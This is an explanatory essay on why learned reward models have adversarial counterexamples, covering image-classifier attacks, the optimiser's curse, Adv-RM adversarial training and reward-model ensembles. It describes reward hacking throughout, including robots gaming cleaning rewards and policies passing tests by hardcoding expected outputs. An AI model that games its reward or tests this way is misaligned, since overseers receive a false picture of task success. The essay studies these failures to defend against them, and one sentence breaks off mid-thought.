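# Learned concepts in reward functions and their adversarial counterexamples

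## Why a reward function must refer to learned concepts

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase the numerical score that a *reward function* gives its behaviour. In chess and Atari games, the rules determine the score. Tasks such as cleaning an office or answering a question helpfully have no built-in score, so developers build a reward function for them, usually by training a second model on examples of good and bad work. The second model mistakenly gives high scores to some inputs that lack the property it is meant to detect. These inputs are *adversarial counterexamples*, and training reinforces whatever behaviour produces them. *Reward hacking* is the wider phenomenon in which the score rises without the intended result.

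### The office-cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. A programmer writing its reward function by hand would have to start from the robot's camera images. Even a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers, and the function must take that list and return a high value when the office is clean. The programmer could penalise dark patches on a pale floor, but that rule would also penalise shadows and carpet patterns, and it would miss a puddle of clear water. A sheet of paper is litter on the floor but not on a desk. In the paper's own, harder example, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, because somebody probably wants the phone back, and no formula over pixels contains that fact about people.

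Nate Soares (2015) made the same point about a simpler concept in *The Value Learning Problem*. He called it difficult if not impossible to specify by hand what counts as a cat in a video stream, but noted that a system can still be trained to recognise cats. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Its first assumption is that because machine learning can learn fuzzy concepts from enough labelled data, it should be able to learn whatever fuzzy concepts a user's intentions involve. The paper also points out that a correct reward function trivially exists, namely one that rewards the agent if and only if its history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. Nobody can write that function down because nobody can define the set.

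A designer could instead reward something cruder that a program can check. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it may make messes so that it can clean them.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "abstract rewards" as a source of reward hacking. It argues that sophisticated reward functions will need to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether the robot has met a conceptual goal. Developers will possibly have to train neural networks or similar models to recognise these concepts, and adversarial counterexamples can fool such models. More generally, a learned reward function over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along even one dimension.

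The first step is hard to dispute for any task like the robot's. The second step was qualified with "possibly" in 2016, but that qualification is mostly unnecessary now because the graders described below are all neural networks or people. The passage claims only that a vulnerability exists, and doesn't address how often a system in training reaches the bad inputs. The same paper proposes remedies, including training on the counterexamples, but doesn't guarantee that they are sufficient.

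### How a concept becomes a number

The simplest way to use a learned concept as a reward is to train a classifier. People label pictures of offices "clean" or "not clean", a network learns to predict the label, and the probability it assigns to "clean" becomes the reward.

For an answer to a question, people struggle to give consistent marks but can usually tell which of two answers is better. A *reward model* is a network that turns such choices into a score. The standard recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and a rater picks item A over item B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

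P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and, for a pair in which the rater chose A, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −ln P(A over B).

For example, a user might ask how to get a coffee stain out of a carpet. Answer A describes blotting with cold water, and answer B is a polite refusal. The reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and this gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% predicted chance that the rater will choose A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and the correction to the network is larger. Training on many pairs in which raters prefer answers like A might widen the gap to 2, which would raise the predicted chance to 88% and lower the loss when the rater chooses A to 0.13.

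The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the rater's choice equally well, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt. The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes on easy pairs. At a gap of 10 points, a rater would choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 times. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. To allow for mistakes on easy pairs, they assumed a constant chance of rater error, however large the gap.

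The third route is a *judge*, a general language model that receives the task, the output and an instruction such as "does this match the reference solution?". Its verdict becomes the reward, and in the experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) it is the only reward. No network is trained specifically for this purpose, but the concept is still learned, because what the judge counts as "correct" comes from the data its developers trained it on. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites findings that training exploits biases of judge models, and that it can produce outputs that meet the letter of a rubric (a written list of criteria) while their overall quality falls. The word *grader* covers classifiers, reward models, judges and human raters, which all do the same job in training.

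### The training loop and the KL penalty

The *policy* is the model being trained to choose actions or write responses. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides learning from preferences into four repeating phases. The policy produces behaviour; a human or synthetic labeller compares pairs of behaviours; the reward model is fitted to these comparisons; and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score higher under the reward model. Developers can also fit the reward model once and freeze it, which requires less labelling. Leike and colleagues reported that agents then learn to exploit loopholes in the frozen model, because no new feedback arrives to correct it.

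In the last phase of training a language model, roughly, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. Only the grader measures helpfulness in this step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the reward function is fitted to predict comparisons but used to train an agent, and that a function that predicts comparisons well may still lead to poor policies.

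Developers commonly add a charge for drift, the *KL penalty*. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to a response y, and π(y) for the probability under the current policy. Training then raises the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting model, which gives the penalty its name, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The optimal policy π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing y and r(y) is the grader's score.

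How often the optimal policy writes a flawed response can depend heavily on β. Suppose the starting model writes a certain flawed response once in a million attempts, and the grader scores it 3 points above all other responses, which score the same as each other. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the flawed response about 20 times in a million. With β at 0.3 it does so about 2% of the time, and with β at 0.1 practically always. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it discourages an excellent response that the starting model seldom writes just as much as an equally rare flawed one.

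### What the examples leave open

Labels determine a function's values only at the labelled points. If twenty yes-or-no features described an office completely, there would be 1,048,576 possible offices. If people labelled 10,000 of them without a mistake, 1,038,576 would remain unlabelled, and 2^1,038,576 different functions would match every label. A network's design and training favour some of these functions over others, which is why learned concepts work at all, but the labels do not guarantee that the favoured function is the one the labellers had in mind.

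Soares retold an old parable about a classifier that learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did well on pictures held back from training but failed on new ones. The photographers had taken one set on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and the classifier had learned to detect brightness. Soares argued that the same thing could happen with values. If a system is trained on real cases of happy people with high ratings and real cases of suffering with low ones, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good. Cheap animatronic figures satisfy that rule, and the designers probably wouldn't think to include them in the training set, labelled as worthless. The system could ask its operators about features that the data leave ambiguous, but there are very many of these. Soares imagined a system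 that spends its first weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

Leike and colleagues argued that, in principle, even a lookup table would learn the correct reward function given unlimited data from the right distribution. In practice, success depends on how well a model generalises from the limited number of labels people can afford. They thought this might get easier for systems that have already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation for other purposes.

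The labelled examples must come from the right distribution, which is hard to ensure because they mostly record what some earlier policy did, and training changes the policy's behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a stand-in for the true reward that correlates with it on the behaviour of a base policy. The proxy may diverge arbitrarily from the true reward in situations that the base policy rarely or never enters. High accuracy on held-back examples from the base policy therefore doesn't limit how large the errors can be in those situations.

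### Diamonds, and what a label refers to

More labels would still not determine what the labels refer to. Writers often use diamond as the example because, unlike cleanliness, it seems to have a precise definition: carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The Alignment Forum's entry *diamond maximizer* leaves the remaining details of the definition open, provided it has no unforeseen maximum at things that nobody would call diamonds, which is a demanding condition.

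Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that people care about things they infer and do not directly see, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, the amount of diamond in a vault is a latent variable that a person might infer from the vault's camera picture. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* notes that an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds can take control of the camera and show itself such pictures. In Wentworth's example, a person ranks possible worlds by looking at snapshots and puts the worlds with mass graves in the news at the bottom, so the system learns to keep mass killings out of the news. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model of it. Some variables may correspond to nothing, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

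A present-day rater who compares two answers about medication sees only the two texts. The rater wants the advice to be true, but the label records only an estimate of whether it is. A reward model that perfectly reproduced raters' choices would also reproduce their mistakes. It also helps little that a capable system may know what people mean by "diamond". Soares stressed that being smart enough to work out people's intention does not make a system act on it; someone has to build the system to pursue that intention.

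An older version of the problem arises when an agent replaces the model of the world in which its goal was defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that starts with classical physics and has a goal that refers to the movement of atoms. When it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer applies to anything. In Soares's diamond version, the programmers define the goal by counting carbon atoms, and the system then develops a nuclear model containing only protons, neutrons and electrons. If it finds no carbon in the new model, it rates all outcomes there as equally good, and its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Humans can easily see that a nucleus with six protons is carbon, but Arbital's detailed entry on this case reports no candidate formula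 for drawing that conclusion in general.

de Blanc did offer a method for small cases. If the old goal is a function U on the states of the old model, one looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and scores a new state by U(φ(state)). He chose the map so that each model, translated through it, would predict the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. His test was an agent that believes it stands in a corridor of four cells, wants to be at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs sent the ends to the ends and split the middle cell almost evenly between two old ones, so the goal survived. He called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

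How much of this applies to a reward model that scores text? Not the crisis in de Blanc's strict form, I would not expect,

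## How a learned concept comes to have adversarial counterexamples

Researchers first found adversarial counterexamples in image classifiers, which learned their concepts from labelled examples, as reward functions do. The work on images is still the most thorough account of how such a concept goes wrong.

### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little one has to change a picture to change a network's answer. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which

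f(x + r) = l,

where f is the classifier and every pixel of x + r stays within its permitted range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it. Their program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make the wrong label more probable, while paying a penalty for the size of the total change. This worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. With changes that people could hardly see, they made the image network AlexNet label an assortment of ordinary pictures "ostrich". They called such images *adversarial examples*. An image that gets the label "ostrich" without showing an ostrich is a counterexample to the network's learned concept of an ostrich.

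Random changes caused far fewer errors than changes found by search. One small network read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a searched-for change averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused only 5%, so a developer who tested this network with noisy pictures would have called it robust. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could barely read the digits, about half the network's answers were still correct.

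Some counterexamples found for one network also fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. When they enlarged the changes in the first network's counterexamples to 0.1 per pixel, the images fooled the second network 43% of the time, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. Without the enlargement, the figure was only 5.9%. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that counterexamples lie in pockets of very low probability, scattered so densely that almost every image has one nearby.

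### Many small changes that add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. This was a simpler explanation than earlier guesses, which had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If a search can change each input by at most ε, it raises the score most by increasing every input with a positive weight by ε and decreasing every input with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average absolute value m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The same limit on each change therefore allows a larger rise in the score when there are more inputs.

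For example, a score might be a weighted sum of 10,000 numbers that vary independently with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where every weight has a size of 0.01. The variance of the score is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a score of 5 or more occurs by chance in about one in 3.5 million inputs. Moving every number by 0.05, a twentieth of its standard deviation, in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. This gives an average input a score that natural inputs almost never reach.

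If each input instead moves up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then 0.05, a hundred times smaller, although every input has moved just as far. This is why the network of Szegedy and colleagues withstood random noise but not changes found by a search.

The effect also depends on the number of inputs. To keep the standard deviation at 1 with only 100 inputs, the weights must have a size of 0.1, and the same move of 0.05 shifts the score by 0.5. In general, the shift is ε times the square root of n, which would be 48 for the 921,600 numbers in the cleaning robot's camera image. Real pixels are correlated and real networks are not linear, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how any particular network behaves.

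Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a one-step attack that changes every pixel by ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's error. With ε at 0.25 on handwritten digits, a neural network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The network also gave wrong answers across broad, continuous stretches along the direction of the attack, which is evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets.

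*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption behind this explanation. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and apply a single linear formula within each region. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, an image and its counterexample should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out the strict reading but weakens the arithmetic less, because a score's slope can change many times along a path while the score keeps rising steadily. Neither result explains why training gives a network weights that an attacker can exploit.

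### Real patterns outside the human concept

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the network relies on such patterns because they help it predict the labels. They defined a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has changed every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is a *non-robust feature*. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, regardless of whether the features it uses are robust.

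Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features carry real information about the classes. It used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it ran as follows:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Search for a tiny change that makes an ordinary trained network answer "cat". To a person the picture still shows a dog.
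3. Label the altered picture "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing else.
5. Test the new network on normal photographs with correct labels.

The new training set looks completely mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it classified 63.3% of the normal test photographs correctly. Ordinary training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the corresponding figures were 87.9% with the new training set and 96.6% with ordinary training.

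In that version the new labels were random, so the visible content of the pictures was almost useless for predicting them. A harsher version assigned the labels by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that learned the visible content would call real dogs cats and fail the test. The trained network still scored 43.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect holds up, although the second figure is noticeably lower.

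A network can learn to recognise real cats from altered pictures of dogs only if the alterations contain something that real photographs of cats also contain. The search that produced the alterations therefore found patterns that accompany cats in the data but that people neither notice nor mean when they say "cat". A network trained on labels cannot tell that ears are part of the concept and that a faint but equally predictive texture is not.

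Non-robust features are a harder problem than the one in the parable of the tanks, where new photographs exposed the mistake. These features still predict the label in new photographs from the same source, so a network that relies on them scores well on held-out examples. Collecting more examples of the same kind would only confirm that the features predict the label. The mistake appears when something changes these features without changing the object, as an adversarial search does.

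The meaning of "robust" in these definitions also depends on which changes people decide are too small to matter. They normally choose changes that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are in this sense a human phenomenon, because they come from a mismatch between what people treat as similar and what predicts the label.

### Rival explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that counterexamples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed some that do not exploit non-robust features and that a new network learns nothing from about the classes. Crawford and colleagues call these *adversarial bugs*, blind spots specific to one trained network, and measured how common they are.

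To tell whether a counterexample exploits a pattern in the data or a bug in one network, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting point. If a counterexample also changes the answers of these four, it has probably altered a pattern that is in the data. If it doesn't, it is probably a bug. They measured this on a scale where 0 means that the counterexample has no effect on the other networks, and 1 means that it has as much effect as switching between ordinary images of the two classes. When the attack could change each pixel by only 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, 64.3% of the successful counterexamples fell below 0.1 on this scale. When it could change each pixel by up to 8/255, only 0.2% did. A search therefore finds mostly bugs when it can barely change the image, and nearly always uses patterns from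 the data when it can change more.

Bugs are also fragile. When the experimenters flipped, cropped or slightly rotated counterexamples designed to fool only one network, about 86% returned to their correct label. Ordinary counterexamples kept the wrong label 95% of the time after the same changes.

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. The reading for one feature then includes a little of every feature that overlaps with it. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty other features. If an attacker activates all fifty at a strength of 0.2, the reading for "cat" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, even though no cat is present. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the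 overlaps seldom cause problems. The sum has the same form as ε·m·n in the linear explanation, but here the small changes are to features inside the network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using toy networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and training them to withstand attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, an indirect measure suggested that more robust versions have less superposition. They could not control the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes such a network robust.

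In another artificial task, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack directly from the overlaps between features. Attacks found by search pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be identical. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also trained image classifiers on real photographs, adding a layer whose width controls how much the classes have to overlap. Successful attacks on these classifiers showed the structure that the theory predicts. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other things can also do so.

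The two accounts may describe the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Networks trained to withstand attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to store and so less overlap between them. The strong features were thirty times as large as the weak ones, so the clean split is not very surprising. The result also comes from a single author working only with toy models.

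*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) disputes that the patterns are always meaningless to people. Averaging the changes found for many different networks revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog. Part of what looks like noise may therefore be a faint image of the wrong class, though the paper does not claim that this is the only factor.

There is still no agreed explanation for why learned concepts have adversarial counterexamples, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge. For a reward function, the most important question is whether they come from bugs in one network or from misleading patterns that other networks also learn. A second grader, trained separately, would probably not share the first one's bugs, but if both learned from the same data, they could easily rely on the same misleading patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues found an early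 sign of this when they averaged the outputs of twelve digit-reading networks. The average still misread 87.9% of the images altered to fool just one of the twelve.

### When training does the searching

A classifier that sorts holiday photographs can have millions of counterexamples and still work well for years. The photographs people ordinarily upload are almost never counterexamples, so someone would have to search for one deliberately.

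Training pushes a policy toward whatever behavior the reward function scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. Amodei and colleagues described the relationship between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial for this reason. They added that the learning system usually has the advantage, since it may be powerful while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. The policy can learn to exploit the reward function's mistakes without representing the reward function or aiming to deceive it.

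Image attacks normally have to stay close to a real picture, but a policy can produce outputs that resemble nothing in the labelled examples. Learned concepts can be very unreliable on such outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier and counted every answer given with more than 50% confidence as an error. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence in those errors was 92.8%. A different type of network, which responds only to inputs close to ones it has stored, made no errors on the same noise, but it generalised too poorly to be a practical replacement.

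An image attack usually has access to the network's internals, so it can calculate which way to change each pixel, whereas a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning gets only the scores of the outputs it has tried. A language model also cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as an attack can change a pixel, and a KL penalty penalizes text that the starting model would very rarely write. The image results are good reason to expect that a learned reward function contains high-scoring mistakes, but they do not show how quickly training will find them.

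### Why one bad dimension is enough

A reward function may be open to hacking if it is pathologically high along a single dimension, as a 2016 paper noted. Training pushes towards the function's maximum, wherever that is, while tests mostly measure its average accuracy on typical examples and so can miss the problem.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. Suppose a learned reward function judges offices on 1,000 aspects and gets 999 of them right. On the last one, it has learned from the examples to add 0.1 points for every litre of bleach used. No labelled example involved more than 2 litres, so within the data this mistake adds at most 0.2 points and hardly affects any test of accuracy. If a spotless office earns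 20 points from the other 999 aspects, a robot that pours away 500 litres earns 50 points without cleaning anything.

Capping the reward, a remedy that Amodei and colleagues list, would help only a little here. With a cap of 20 points, the robot would reach the maximum by pouring away 200 litres, which might still be easier than cleaning the office.

More dimensions also mean more opportunities for this kind of mistake. If each of 1,000 dimensions independently has a 0.1% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one is badly wrong is 63%.

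The dimension need not be something with a name, like bleach. In the linear example it was a combination of 10,000 tiny changes, none of which would look suspicious by itself. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found directions like this in real image classifiers. Adding a single, nearly invisible pattern to natural images changed the network's answer for most of them, and the same pattern often worked on other networks. A reward function with a comparable weakness would be especially easy to exploit, because the policy could raise its score on nearly all prompts with a single habit instead of finding a new counterexample for each one.

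### The optimiser's curse

Even a grader without any pathological dimension overrates the outputs it ranks highest. This effect, known as the *optimiser's curse*, follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose the score of each candidate answer is

score = true value + error,

where the true value and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the grader is unbiased. The variances add up to 2, which gives the score a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 3.24. The best-looking of 1,000 candidates therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58.

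The true value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The winning answer's true value and error are each about 2.29. A perfect grader would have picked an answer with a true value of 3.24.

| Candidates | Score of the winner | Its true value | Its error | True value under a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
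| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A better grader shrinks the error but does not remove it. If the standard deviation of the error is σ, the error's share of the winning score is σ²/(1 + σ²). Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share from a half to a fifth.

The true value is still rising in every row of the table. Under these assumptions, stronger selection makes the score more misleading but never makes the answer worse. The optimiser's curse alone therefore cannot produce overoptimisation, in which the score rises while the reference score falls.

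That reassuring result holds only if the errors are independent of the true values and very large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. If the errors have heavier tails than the true values, the top scores come mostly from a few enormous errors. The derivation also assumes that the candidates are independent draws from a fixed source. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because each round of training changes the policy that generates the next candidates.

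Repeated selection can reach scores that independent sampling almost never would. For the linear score with 10,000 inputs, suppose a search starts from an average example, which scores 0. Each round makes 1,000 variants of the current example by randomly moving every input up or down by 0.05, then keeps the variant with the highest score. One random variant typically changes the score by 0.05, and the best of 1,000 raises it by about 0.16. The score rises by 5 after 31 rounds and by 10 after 62. Assuming that small changes to the example do not affect its true value, all of this increase is error. The search uses 62,000 scores and no information about the grader's internals, while independent draws from the original distribution would need roughly 10²³ attempts to reach a score of 10.

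Without access to the grader's weights, the search has to make larger changes. After 31 rounds, a typical input has moved by about 0.28, whereas a search with access to the weights needed only 0.05 for the same gain. The 0.28 change is still well within the normal variation of 1.

The true value in this example stays the same, but it would fall if the exploit also did harm. Suppose each further step in some direction adds 3 points of error to the score and lowers the true value by 1 point. The score rises by 2 points per step, so training reinforces the step. After ten steps, the score is 20 points higher and the true value is 10 points lower.

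## The view that counterexamples can be trained out

Developers can search for a grader's mistakes before they use it as a reward. When they find an output with an undeserved high score, they label it as bad, add it to the training examples and train the grader again.

Programmers treat bugs in much the same way. They can rarely prove that a large program has none, but they test it, fix the failures they find and keep the failing cases as tests for later versions. Most software becomes reliable enough to use. The developers of a grader also have some advantages over the policy. They can look inside the grader, whereas an ordinary policy only gets scores, and they can show the most suspicious outputs to people. The grader also only has to be right about the texts that training can lead a policy to write, not about every possible text.

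### The proposals of 2016

Amodei and colleagues included this idea, which they called *counterexample resistance*, among their remedies for reward hacking. They suggested borrowing defences from research on image classifiers, such as *adversarial training* (finding counterexamples, labelling them correctly and training on them). They expected counterexample resistance to solve only part of the problem, because an agent can also hack its reward without fooling a learned concept, for example by tampering with the sensor that records its score.

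A more ambitious proposal turns the reward function into an agent that would explore the environment for situations that the system rates highly but a person would label as bad. In the office, a second robot might lift the rugs and open the cupboards after the first one has finished. Amodei and colleagues noted that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a "somewhat subtle" sense, than the agent it checks, and they left open how to ensure this.

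Amodei and colleagues also proposed combining several rewards by taking the average, the minimum or a quantile. Suppose one reward comes from the cleaning robot's own camera and another from a camera on the ceiling. If the robot receives the lower of the two, blocking its own camera no longer raises its reward. It could still hide rubbish from both cameras by pushing it under a rug, and they warned that some bad behaviours might affect all the rewards in the same way.

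In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) argued that if a reward function searched for its own mistakes, having people label the results would be expensive and difficult. They did not build such a system, and their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model instead of people.

### Adv-RM, a policy trained to attack the grader

Adv-RM starts with two reward models: the target, whose score for a response y is r₁(y), and a second model, whose score is r₂(y). Both sets of scores are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method then runs as follows:

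1. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. It earns r₁(y) − λ·r₂(y) if the target scores its response above the average for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it pays a large penalty.
2. Keep only the responses that pass this threshold and for which r₁(y) − λ·r₂(y) is unusually large, at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
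3. Pair each of them with an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target rates above average. Mark the ordinary response as preferred and the attack as rejected.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model in the same way.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ at 10, a response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 gives the attacker a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. An excellent response that both models score at 2 gives 2 − 20 = −18. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the target scores high and the second model scores very low.

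Nobody reads the attacks before they become training data. The method assumes that an attack is bad if the second model gives it a low score. Bukharin and colleagues checked this assumption against a reference score. On ordinary responses, the disagreement between the two models barely correlated with the reference score (−0.05). On the attacker's responses, where the disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. A large disagreement is therefore fairly good evidence that a response is bad, but a small one is almost uninformative.

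The first experiment used reward models with 8 billion parameters. A larger reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, labelled their training data and supplied the reference score. Under a strict criterion, an attack succeeded only if the target scored the response above average while the reference score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 100% of the test prompts. A policy simply trained against the target for three times the best-performing number of steps succeeded on 1.34%, and it often still wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms never met this criterion.

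Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's response and the judge preferred the other one. Human judges confirmed 100% of the attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. In the paper's introduction, they claim over 80% for all three, but the last figure is slightly lower. The rates for overtrained policies were between 18% and 24%. With 50 samples per method, most of these percentages have a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

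Language-model judges sometimes disagreed with the human judges. On the 70-billion-parameter reward model, one language-model judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks, perhaps because the attacks fooled it too. Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation, and the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

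After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues then used real preference data to train policies against the repaired reward model. These policies stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with artificial labels, the best policy score rose only slightly, so most of the gain was in stability. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench went from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the repair did not harm its ordinary performance. The procedure took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for standard training.

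This is good evidence that a search can find and remove some serious errors, but the reference score is a weak point because the 70-billion-parameter reward model that provided it is one of the three that Adv-RM fooled. If a policy learned to exploit a mistake that this model shares with the target, both scores would rise. In the experiments on real data, two general language models also judged the policies, which makes an unnoticed shared mistake less likely.

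### What ensembles can correct

Adv-RM finds errors by comparing two reward models, so it cannot find an error that both make. Ensembles have the same limitation. An ensemble is a set of reward models, usually trained from different random starting points or on different parts of the data, and the policy trains against a combination of their scores.

Averaging reduces the part of the error that differs between models. If each of k reward models has an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

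ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With five models and independent errors, the variance falls to 0.2. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. If true values also have a variance of 1, as assumed earlier for the optimiser's curse, error makes up half of the winning score with a single reward model. Using five models reduces that share to a sixth if their errors are independent, but only to 37.5% if ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, the share stays above a third however many models are added.

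Some ensembles also subtract the standard deviation of the scores, to penalize responses on which the models disagree. If five models score a response at 5, 5, 1, 0 and −1, this lowers its reward considerably. If all five wrongly score a flattering response at 4, the standard deviation is zero and the response keeps its full reward. The correlation of −0.05 also suggests that the penalty mostly adds noise among ordinary responses.

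Bukharin and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. More recently, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained policies on tasks where the reward model was known to be exploitable. One task was *code gaming*, in which a policy passes the visible tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests 3.8% of the time. This rose to 56.9% after training with a single reward model, and to 40.6% after training with an average over several reward models.

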